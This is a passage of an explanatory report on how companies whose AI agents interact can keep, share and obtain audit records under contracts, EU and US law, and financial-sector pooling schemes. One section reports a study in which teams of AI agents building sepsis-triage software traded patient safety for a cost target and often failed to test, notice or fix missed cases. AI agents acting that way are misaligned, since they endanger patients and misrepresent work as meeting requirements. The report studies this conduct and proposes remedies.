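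An agreement can avoid both problems by naming one company to keep the record of which job numbers match, and a substitute to take over if that company is itself under investigation. A platform is a convenient choice, though it may earn money from the conduct in question. Whoever matches the numbers needs the identifiers and times of the records, but not their contents.

### What naming a responsible agent changed

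Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether having one team member responsible for safety makes a difference. They compared single AI agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. These goals conflicted by design, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the software discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

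Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, software built by teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than software built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 1 and 5 points for the other two models. Teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they knew. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents.

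The researchers then tried various remedies. In one, the manager made a programmer the *safety lead*, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain in cases caught compared with an ordinary team, after allowing for differences between models.

| Arrangement | Gain, in percentage points |
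|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 |
| Team with both document and lead | 32 |

The lead alone worked unevenly on two of the five models, and only the combination was reliable. Reviews by other agents did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close it either. This last result is a reason for concern about agreements under which "all parties share responsibility" for audit records.

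The remedy also worked, though less dramatically, when agents built a news recommender that had to choose between popularity and accuracy. The lead and document together brought teams to within a few points of single agents on four of the five models. The explanation is less certain here, because testing, discovery and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap on only one model. In a third set of tasks, where teams wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's.

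Srinivasan and colleagues studied a much easier case than a process shared between companies. Their agents worked towards common goals in a common workspace, and the lead could run the complete system and repair anyone's part of it. A safety lead at the airline can't run or rewrite the agency's agent. An agreement could give a joint lead the right to test the whole chain and stop it, but the experiment does not show that companies would accept or obey one.

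The agents also had no money to gain by neglecting problems outside their own assignments, but they neglected them anyway. A company may likewise leave a record unshared because the problem falls outside its own work, and also because sharing the record is expensive or embarrassing.

### Why firms withhold records

A simple game shows how far self-interest alone can support an exchange of records. The agency and the airline each decide whether to disclose their records of the month's disputed bookings. Disclosing costs a company *c*, in staff time and exposed business information. Receiving the other company's records is worth *b*, because they help to settle complaints. Suppose *c* is 2 and *b* is 5, in thousands of euros. The table gives the agency's result first and the airline's second.

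| | Airline discloses | Airline withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency discloses** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **Agency withholds** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the airline discloses, the agency gets 5 by withholding and 3 by disclosing. If the airline withholds, the agency gets 0 by withholding and −2 by disclosing. Withholding is better for the agency by 2 in both cases, and the airline faces the same payoffs. So both withhold and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had disclosed.

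The result can change if they expect to deal with each other again. Let the *discount factor* δ be the value today of one euro in the next round. It is lower if a company is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose each company discloses until the other withholds, and then never discloses again. Continued disclosure is worth

(*b* − *c*) + δ(*b* − *c*) + δ²(*b* − *c*) + … = (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ).

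A company that withholds gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Disclosure is therefore at least as good if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to δ ≥ *c*/*b*. With these numbers, the threshold is 2/5, or 0.4. At a discount factor of 0.5, continued disclosure is worth 6 and withholding is worth 5, so both companies keep disclosing. At 0.3, disclosure is worth about 4.3, which is less than 5, so the exchange ends.

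Repeated dealing makes disclosure possible but does not guarantee it. If each company expects the other to withhold, neither gains by disclosing first. A contract helps even without penalties, because both sides then know what to expect. Disclosure can also break down if everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody has a reason to disclose in that round, so there is no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agreement that renews is less vulnerable to this problem than one with a fixed end.

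Each company also has to notice when the other withholds records. If the airline takes *k* rounds to discover that the agency's records are incomplete, the agency collects the benefit *k* times before the airline stops disclosing. The condition then becomes δᵏ ≥ *c*/*b*, which raises the threshold for δ from 0.4 to about 0.63 if discovery takes two rounds, and to about 0.93 if it takes twelve. Companies that disclose monthly must therefore be far more patient to sustain the exchange if they check for completeness yearly rather than monthly.

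Penalties make disclosure worthwhile even for less patient companies. If a company that withholds must pay more than 2 to an outside body, disclosing is the better choice even in a single round. If the outside body catches only one case in four, the penalty must exceed 8. A smaller penalty still helps when companies deal with each other repeatedly. For example, a guaranteed penalty of 1 in every round in which a company withholds lowers the patience threshold from 0.4 to 0.2.

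All this assumes that the records are merely inconvenient to share. If this month's records would prove that the agency deliberately ordered expensive tickets, it will hand them over only if the total cost of doing so is no more than the value of the future exchange it would lose by refusing, δ(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ). At a discount factor of 0.5, that value is 3, so even a small refund claim could be enough to make the agency refuse. At 0.9, it is 27. If the agency misbehaves constantly and every disclosure costs it 6, it will refuse however patient it is, because the airline's records are worth only 5 to it.

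A fixed penalty for withholding records works best on companies with little to hide. A clause that lets an arbitrator assume the worst matches the penalty to the breach better, because a company that withholds proof of a serious breach risks being treated as though it had committed one. But it could also punish an honest company that lost its log in a computer failure. The agreement should therefore define acceptable reasons for a missing record. A company that registered hashes of its records with an outside log can at least show that the records once existed.

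## Laws that require, permit or forbid access

Most companies whose agents deal with each other will have no contract about access to records, so whether anyone can obtain them depends on the law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and Smith, 2026) names eight EU laws that companies offering agents may have to follow at once, in addition to industry-specific rules. The EU AI Act is the most specific about logs, but its main duties do not apply yet.

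### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's record-keeping duties cover *high-risk* AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education and employment. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

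The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Act will apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

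The *system provider* is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Another company may provide the system's language model.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so an agent that screens job applicants could probably comply without recording the exact instruction it received from another company's agent.

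**Retention.** System providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same rule for deployers. A deployer may control only part of the log if its agent runs on another company's platform. Data protection law can change the period, and financial firms keep the logs under their own industry's rules. Six months is more than twice the 72 days that Anthropic took to find the false murder tip. It would be short for air travel, because airlines sell seats almost a year ahead and the log of a booking could be deleted before the flight.

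**Access for authorities.** Under *Article 21*, a provider must give a competent authority the system's logs if the authority makes a reasoned request. The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data where they need it. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

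The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act put the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of most systems whose developer also makes the underlying model. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to retain data. A company that refuses an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. National authorities supervise most other systems, so a chain of three agents could involve the AI Office and two national authorities. These authorities must cooperate, but the Act provides for joint investigations only when a category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in at least two member states.

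The AI Office may use the information it collects in these investigations only for the purposes of the Act, so a customer seeking a refund can't count on receiving the AI Office's file. The AI Office must, however, publish the main content of its decisions.

**Supplier cooperation.** Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its model, tools and services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing, unless it clearly stated beforehand that customers must not make that change.

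**Incident reports.** System providers must report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property, to the authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets a general deadline of 15 days, or ten after a death and two after a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the inquiry.

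The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they would not have made Anthropic notice the false tip any sooner. Deployers must inform the system provider and the authorities, but the Act doesn't require either company to tell a counterparty. Article 73 formally started to apply in August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet, so the reporting duty probably has no practical effect so far.

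### No general right to a counterparty's logs

None of these articles gives a company a right to read a counterparty's logs. Article 25 comes closest, because an agent might count as a "service" used in another company's system if that system calls it. Even then, the written agreement it requires only has to cover what the system provider needs to comply with the Act.

Suppose an employer's agent asks a recruitment firm's agent for a shortlist, and the firm's agent asks a testing company's agent to score the applicants. From December 2027, an authority could ask each system provider for the logs that provider controls. The employer would have no such right against the testing company. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant could ask the deployer to explain the system's role in certain decisions, but could not demand the log.

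System providers must also monitor their products after sale and, "where relevant", analyse interactions with other AI systems, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. But they have no matching right to see the other systems' records. Nannini and Smith advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This would show an investigator whom to ask, but the inventory could soon be out of date if the agent chooses its counterparties as it works.

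### Rights to audit a supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial company unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The company can send an outside auditor, and its regulator has the same rights. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance.

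DORA makes audit clauses compulsory, so obtaining one does not depend on bargaining power. A bank could use the clause to inspect the company that hosts its fraud-detection agent, if the agent supports an important function.

DORA's right of inspection covers suppliers, and a counterparty usually isn't one. A bank that issued a traveller's card can't use DORA to inspect the booking agency just because the bank processed the payment. Nor can two banks inspect each other merely because their agents negotiated a loan.

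The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, contains a narrower audit right. A company that decides why and how to use personal data is a *controller*, and one that handles the data on its behalf is a *processor*. The processor must let the controller audit how it handles the data. So if a model provider is the agency's processor, the agency can check the provider's compliance with data protection rules. The airline normally decides for itself how to use passengers' data, which makes it a separate controller, and the GDPR gives the agency no right to audit it.

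### Legal cover for security warnings

A company that shares a security warning may fear a lawsuit, a public-records request or an accusation of collusion. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies may voluntarily share threat information with the government and each other.

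The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers *cyber threat indicators* (information that describes or identifies a threat) and measures to defend against threats. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the law's protections, including limits on liability, exemption from public-records requests and protection of legal privilege. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* adds antitrust protection and limits on how regulators may use the information.

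A harmful instruction that spreads from agent to agent would probably qualify as a threat indicator, as would its source and time of arrival. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. A seller's false claim about a rival offer would probably not qualify. The law also expressly excludes exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans from what it authorises, so companies could not rely on it to pool their pricing agents' logs.

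These protections may soon end. The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress then passed a series of short extensions (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*). The latest lasts until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want protection through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long-term renewal only if it includes a provision on speech.

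EU law also permits organisations to share threat information. DORA lets financial companies do this within trusted groups, and the NIS2 Directive provides for similar exchanges in other important sectors, including air transport. Members of these groups must still respect data protection, confidentiality and competition rules. Separate laws govern how banks share suspicions of money laundering.

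### Court orders after harm

A court can order a company to disclose records even if no contract gives the other side a right to see them. In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other and subpoena them from outsiders, within limits that depend on what is at stake. A company must preserve relevant data once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the company deleted a log before then under its ordinary policy, the court will usually have no reason to penalise the company.

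Most EU countries allow narrower requests for evidence. The revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant disobeys, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as overpaying for a ticket.

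Victims of cartels can use another EU directive to request evidence from the companies involved and from third parties, but they too need enough facts to make their claim plausible. A shopper who has seen only one price would struggle to provide those facts and may first need public price data or a regulator's finding.

### What data protection limits, and what it opens

The European Union left the GDPR's general rules in place when it amended the AI Act. Agents' traces contain a lot of personal data, such as names, travel dates and passport numbers. Under the principle of *data minimisation*, a company may use only the personal data that it needs for its purpose. To compare two versions of an order, the agency and the airline need the job identifier, the fare class and the times, but not the passport number. The agency also can't send a month of customers' traces just because some of them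 might be useful.

The same principle limits how long companies keep logs. It doesn't set a fixed period, so each company has to justify the period it chooses. A company that expects refund claims has a good argument for keeping the order until the trip is over, but a weaker one for keeping the rest of the conversation.

If the agency and the airline share a log store and jointly decide why and how to use the personal data in it, they become *joint controllers*. They must agree how to divide their duties, but a traveller can still exercise data protection rights against either. If both are responsible for a harmful misuse of the data, the traveller can claim full compensation from one, which can then recover the other's share. A cautious airline might therefore prefer to keep its own log and answer specific requests.

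Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR also gives individuals the right to request a copy of their personal data from any controller, which must normally provide it within one month. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the copy must be faithful and intelligible, which can require extracts from documents. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, it ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

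The traveller could presumably obtain the parts of `del-2` and `act-1` that concern the booking. Those two records could settle the refund. The agency might object that an instruction from one agent to another isn't information about the traveller, although this instruction determined which ticket the traveller received. The agency could probably withhold details of its commission.

The right of access to personal data doesn't require a company to have kept a log, and companies can't use it to obtain their own business records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting controllers refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. This could affect people who want evidence for a dispute, depending on how lawmakers and courts define abuse.

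### Trade secrets and confidentiality

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because of that, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An agency's method of ranking fares could qualify. The agency may still show the method to an auditor who is bound by a duty of confidence. If it put the method in a store that every participant could read, it might lose the protection.

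Some of the confidential information in the log belongs to other parties. The travel agency may have promised an airline not to reveal its commission, in which case it can disclose the figure only if the airline consents or the law requires it. A court can limit who reads such evidence. An auditor who only needs to know whether the booking instruction changed from "economy" to "any class" can avoid the problem by not asking for the commission.

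### When a log meant to expose collusion contains prices

Competition law restricts exchanges between rivals. Suppose three online sellers open their pricing agents' logs to each other so that each can check for collusion. One entry, invented here, might contain:

| Field | Seller B's entry | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Current price | €118 | Little, if the price is already public |
| Reason | "A will probably follow if we hold" | How B expects A to behave |
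| Next move | Stay at €118 unless A goes below €115 | How far A can cut before B responds |

The last two fields are the best evidence of tacit collusion, but also the information a cartel member would most want. After reading the entry, Seller A can confidently match €118 because it knows B doesn't plan to cut its price first.

EU competition law bans both agreements and looser coordination that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, exchanging future pricing intentions is one of the most serious kinds of information sharing. A good purpose would not make such an exchange lawful. The EU's courts also presume that a company which receives such information and stays in the market takes it into account. US law restricts these exchanges too, but courts there usually weigh the effects of an exchange that isn't part of a price-fixing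 agreement.

Sellers can reduce the risk by each sending their log to an outside analyst, who compares the logs and never passes the entries on. The analyst should have no stake in the sellers' profits and should work apart from anyone who sets prices.

Even the analyst's conclusion may be sensitive. If the analyst tells B that A matched every price rise, B learns that raising prices is safe. The finding should therefore go first to the competition authority, or to lawyers who keep it from the pricing staff. The analyst also faces legal risks. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had helped run cartels in products it did not sell.

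Sharing older and pooled figures carries less antitrust risk. US antitrust agencies used to accept certain exchanges between competitors if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, and each statistic combined data from at least five firms, none contributing more than 25% of the total. They withdrew this guidance in 2023. Data that met the old thresholds would have lacked much of what an investigator needs, because AI agents' price plans can change within hours.

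Article 74 of the AI Act requires authorities that supervise AI systems to report annually to competition authorities on anything potentially relevant to competition law. These reports could include evidence of collusion, but yearly reporting is slow, and most pricing agents will probably not be classed as high-risk.

### The flight booking in the EU and across the Atlantic

The answers in this table are inferences from the rules above, because no court has applied those rules to a chain of agents like this one.

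| Question | All companies in the EU | Airline in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI Act require a log of the booking? | Probably not, since flight booking is not a listed high-risk use | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Can the traveller demand the records? | Probably, for the parts about the traveller | Probably, if the airline offers flights to people in the EU, but enforcement is harder |
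| Can the agency demand the airline's log? | Not without a contract or a court order | The same, though US courts can order broader disclosure |
| May the two companies compare orders? | Yes, if they share only what the complaint requires | Yes, but the agency also needs a legal basis for sending personal data to the US |
| Does cybersecurity law protect the exchange? | Not for an ordinary booking mistake | Not for an ordinary booking mistake; probably for a planted instruction, while the 2015 law lasts |

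The first answer could differ for the traveller's own agent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026, under which the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its documents. A disclaimer would not be enough if other documents suggested such uses were feasible. From December 2027, a general-purpose assistant might therefore need logs while a specialised booking agent did not. In the flight example, the company required to keep a log would then be the one whose agent passed the request on correctly.

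The agency can still transfer the data if the airline is American, but the transfer is more complicated. The agency could rely on the airline's certification under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework or on standard contractual clauses. The GDPR also has an exception for transfers that are necessary for a legal claim, but that exception fits a specific dispute much better than a continuous feed of logs.

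US courts could also make the airline's record easier to obtain, because a federal court can order a company in its district to provide evidence for a lawsuit abroad. Few travellers would hire an American lawyer over one fare, so this route is more realistic for the agency or for a group of customers.

### Proposals for logging, identity and liability

Anita Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that current liability law assumes one agent with an identifiable developer, deployer and user. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But if three companies' agents cause harm together, the law doesn't determine how much each company owes.

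Older doctrines have similar gaps. Product liability law distinguishes whoever assembles a product from the makers of its parts, but an agent may choose the "parts" while it works. An employer answers for acts it authorised, whereas nobody may have approved the particular chain of agents. Courts can also hold several wrongdoers responsible together, but a claimant still has to show what each contributed. Srinivasan therefore proposes three reforms:

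- a mandatory record of every hand-over between agents, including the instructions, the output and the developer
- a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer
- explicit rules for dividing liability

Mandatory logs would provide the evidence missing from many disputes, but Srinivasan doesn't specify who may read them, so they could remain as inaccessible as voluntary ones. They would also contain personal data and prices, so the limits above would apply.

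To be useful, an agent's identity would need to name its deployer as well as its developer. The developer may have built a travel agency's agent properly, while the agency configured it to favour fares with high commissions. People who run downloaded models might ignore an identity requirement altogether.

Srinivasan offers three options for liability. Suppose the business-class ticket cost the traveller an extra €600, and the fault lay with the agency.

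| Option | Who pays the traveller | Who most needs the records |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Any liable company can have to pay the full €600 | The company that paid, to recover money from the others |
| Proportional fault | Each company pays its own share | The traveller, to prove the shares |
| Presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer | That developer, unless it disproves its responsibility | The developer |

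Joint and several liability would help the traveller most. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that it could work for groups of agents once the law settles who is responsible for each individual agent. The GDPR already uses a version of it. But a rich company may end up paying for a poor one's mistake. If the airline were jointly liable and the agency went bankrupt, the airline could lose the whole €600 even though it sold exactly what the agency ordered. Large companies might then refuse to deal with small ones, or demand intrusive access to their logs first.

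Proportional fault avoids that unfairness, but the traveller still has to prove who was at fault. A presumption against the orchestrator works well if one company chose all the agents, but no company did so in the flight booking. If a court treated the user's agent as the orchestrator, its developer would need records held by the agency to prove that it was not at fault.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the AI Act regulates models and systems as if they were fixed products, relies on providers' disclosures even though many companies share responsibility, and gives regulators only occasional views of agents that act continuously. The 2026 amendments to Article 25 partly address the second criticism, but they apply only along the supply chain, so they don't cover a counterparty that supplied nothing.

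More continuous supervision would require regulators to have standing access to private activity, which brings privacy and security risks. It would also require staff, and Gardhouse and colleagues themselves warn that governments struggle to provide the necessary expertise and money. An authority could therefore have the legal right to see every hand-over but too few staff to review them.

National laws would also leave gaps between countries. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that the companies and infrastructure behind such systems are spread across many jurisdictions. If the United States required hand-over records and the EU did not, the American airline would have to keep the order it received, but the European agency would not have to keep a record of the permission its agent ignored.

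## How banks and securities markets pool records

Financial regulators have dealt for decades with misconduct that no single firm can see. A trader can mislead the market with orders on several exchanges, and a money launderer can move cash through a chain of banks, while each firm records only the activity it handles. Some oversight arrangements let firms share information about a customer once something looks suspicious, and others continuously collect all firms' records in one place.

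| Scheme | Who supplies what | Who may look, and why | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Audit Trail (US) | Exchanges and brokers: every order in shares and listed options | Regulators, to supervise the markets | Codes instead of customers' names; regulatory use only |
| COSMIC (Singapore) | Six banks: details of customers who show warning signs | The banks concerned and the regulator, to stop financial crime | Thresholds for sharing; confidentiality rules |
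| Section 314(b) (US) | Registered financial firms: whatever they choose to share about a suspicion | The firms that take part, to identify and report money laundering or terrorist financing | Yearly registration; limits on use |
| TMNL (Netherlands, until 2024) | Five banks: payments by business customers | TMNL's analysts, to find suspicious networks for the banks to investigate | Codes instead of names |

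### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Trading took place on many venues, each with its own records, and regulators took almost five months to publish a full reconstruction. Twenty days after the crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a single record of every order, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

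The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the sources investigators used before the consolidated audit trail. For decades the SEC sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, until an electronic version replaced them in the late 1980s. Later, separate systems tracked orders for Nasdaq shares and for options. Merging these sources was slow and prone to error, partly because some had no detailed field in common that could be used to match their records.

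The SEC adopted the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was complete, 14 years after the flash crash.

Brokers and exchanges must report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The invented example below shows how the CAT links these reports when a broker splits one customer's order between two exchanges.

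| Who reports | Event | Order numbers in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Receives an order for 1,000 shares | B-17 |
| Broker | Sends 600 to Exchange X | B-17, R-1 |
| Exchange X | Accepts the order | R-1, X-52 |
| Exchange X | Executes it | X-52 |
| Broker | Sends 400 to Exchange Y | B-17, R-2 |
| Exchange Y | Accepts the order | R-2, Y-88 |
| Exchange Y | Cancels it at the broker's request | Y-88 |

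Each report shares a number with at least one other, so the central computer can follow the chain and give all seven reports one overall number. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain approach".

The flight booking's records relied on a job number, `trip-77`, that every company had to pass on unchanged. In the CAT, each firm only has to agree on a number with the next one. Under that system, a booking agency could start a new job number and the records could still be linked, because it would have to report which incoming request led to its order. A firm that leaves out such a link in the CAT gets an error message and has to correct it within days. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design for agents, nobody is responsible for checking for missing links.

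The older electronic questionnaire covers only completed trades. The CAT also shows withdrawn orders, which regulators need to investigate *spoofing*, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders without intending to execute them. A record of only completed deals between AI agents would likewise omit useful evidence, such as offers that a seller's agent made and withdrew to create a false impression of scarcity.

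Only the SEC and the market's self-regulatory organisations can search the CAT, and only for regulatory purposes. The self-regulatory organisations are the exchanges, which police their own members, and FINRA, which oversees brokers. Brokers supply much of the data but cannot search it. A trading firm with access could work out its rivals' strategies from their orders and trade against them, or check whether fellow members of a cartel were keeping to their agreement.

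This arrangement leaves some conflicts of interest, because the exchanges that jointly own the CAT are also businesses. FINRA complains that four exchange groups hold 21 of the 27 votes on the committee that runs the CAT, which lets them impose costs on everyone else.

### Cost, privacy and legality

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Much of the increase came from the volume of data. The plan's estimate was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. In September 2025 the SEC let the exchanges scale back some requirements to save money (InvestmentNews, *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*, 2025). The budget for 2026 is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original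 estimate.

The original plan also required the CAT to hold customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Critics feared that hackers would steal this information, or that the government would use it to watch ordinary investors. The SEC dropped the requirement in stages. In 2020 it excused the exchanges from collecting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers, and in February 2025 it excused them from collecting Americans' names and addresses. In January 2026 it ended all collection of customer information and let the exchanges delete what they already held.

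Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers, because the CAT gives each customer a code. They have to ask a broker who the customer is. This slows investigations, but a thief who copied the whole database would get trading patterns without names.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has led to two legal disputes. The first is about who pays for it. A federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding order in 2025. The SEC approved a new arrangement on 16 March 2026, and opponents of the funding model went back to court eight days later. The second, a class action in Texas, disputes whether the SEC had the authority to make the exchanges build the CAT. In February 2026 the judge extended a pause in that case until 15 July.

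In April 2026 the SEC opened a comprehensive review to consider, among other things, whether to replace the CAT with a different system. At the time, the CAT was running without customers' names and on a reduced budget, and both lawsuits were unresolved.

### Banks that share after a warning sign

Banks in Singapore share much less. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed COSMIC with six large commercial banks and launched it in April 2024. The law governing COSMIC allows a bank to share a customer's information only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows certain objectively defined "red flags" (MAS, 2024). Sharing is voluntary and covers three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the funding of weapons of mass destruction.

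The original proposal, which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information* (2021) describes, had three kinds of message:

- **Request:** a bank asks another bank about a customer who has crossed a first threshold of suspicion.
- **Provide:** a bank that sees stronger signs sends information to another bank without waiting for a question.
- **Alert:** a bank with serious suspicions about a customer warns all the participating banks.

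Banks share more information as the evidence grows, as in the staged inspection of an agent's log. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) can see what the banks share and can inspect their safeguards, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information* (2023). It can therefore spot a pattern that none of the banks has noticed.

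In COSMIC's first year, the banks closed more than 1,150 suspicious accounts, and the shared information exposed two suspicious networks. *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026) takes these figures from an evaluation by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The figures show that banks will use such a platform voluntarily, but not how many of the account holders were criminals or how many accounts the banks would have closed anyway.

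An account closure is also serious for an innocent customer, especially if the other large banks have received the same warning. MAS plans to extend the platform to more banks and risks within two years, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS is weighing wider sharing against this danger. According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026), the expanded platform will also allow sharing in "significant cases".

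The United States has a looser scheme. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 protects financial firms from liability when they share information to identify and report possible money laundering or terrorist financing. A firm has to register each year with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, and check that any firm it shares with has registered too. It must keep the information confidential and use it only for purposes the rules allow, such as deciding whether to keep a customer.

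Under FinCEN's 2020 guidance, a bank can ask another bank about a transaction without first concluding that it is suspicious or linking it to a particular crime. However, it generally may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report with the government, so the other bank might not learn how serious the suspicion is. Banks don't have to answer each other's questions, and no central platform shows who has shared what.

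### The Dutch attempt at continuous pooling

In 2020 five Dutch banks, among them ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO, founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) to search their combined payments for patterns that no single bank could see. The banks replaced names with codes and sent TMNL payments by business customers, whether or not anything looked wrong. When TMNL found a suspicious pattern, the banks involved investigated their own customers.

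A Dutch bill would have given joint monitoring a firmer legal basis and extended it to private customers. The Dutch data protection authority objected in 2022 that this would amount to mass surveillance, because nearly everyone in the database would be innocent.

EU law then took a narrower approach. The anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024 and due to apply from July 2027, allows banks to form partnerships to share information, but only about customers who present a higher risk or about whom they need more information to judge the risk. A pool that contains every business customer does not fit that description. In 2024 the banks decided to end the joint monitoring in its existing form, citing the new rules.

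### What a trigger misses

A trigger protects most customers, since their banks never share anything about them. It works well if at least one bank is likely to notice a problem. Suppose dirty money passes through three banks and each independently has a 25% chance of becoming suspicious. At least one will do so 58% of the time, and it can then question the other two. If each bank has only a 2% chance, the figure falls to 6%.

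A trigger helps banks follow up a suspicion, while a pool can also reveal suspicious activity that no bank had noticed. Among AI agents, a trigger therefore suits a suspected lie in a negotiation but not tacit collusion. However, a pool exposes everybody's records to find a few offenders, and the EU in effect decided that this exposure was not justified for bank payments.

Competition authorities' routine screening of bids and prices offers a compromise. Idowu and colleagues explain that a full audit follows only when screening produces a strong enough warning. Now that the CAT holds no names, it works in much the same way.

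### How much pooling helped in Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, ran the most detailed experiment on pooled payments. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) used artificial payments instead of real ones. Researchers first mapped who would plausibly pay whom, including employers, shops and relatives abroad, then simulated payments day by day and compared the overall patterns with real statistics. The data covered 6 countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to *Project Aurora Phase 2*.

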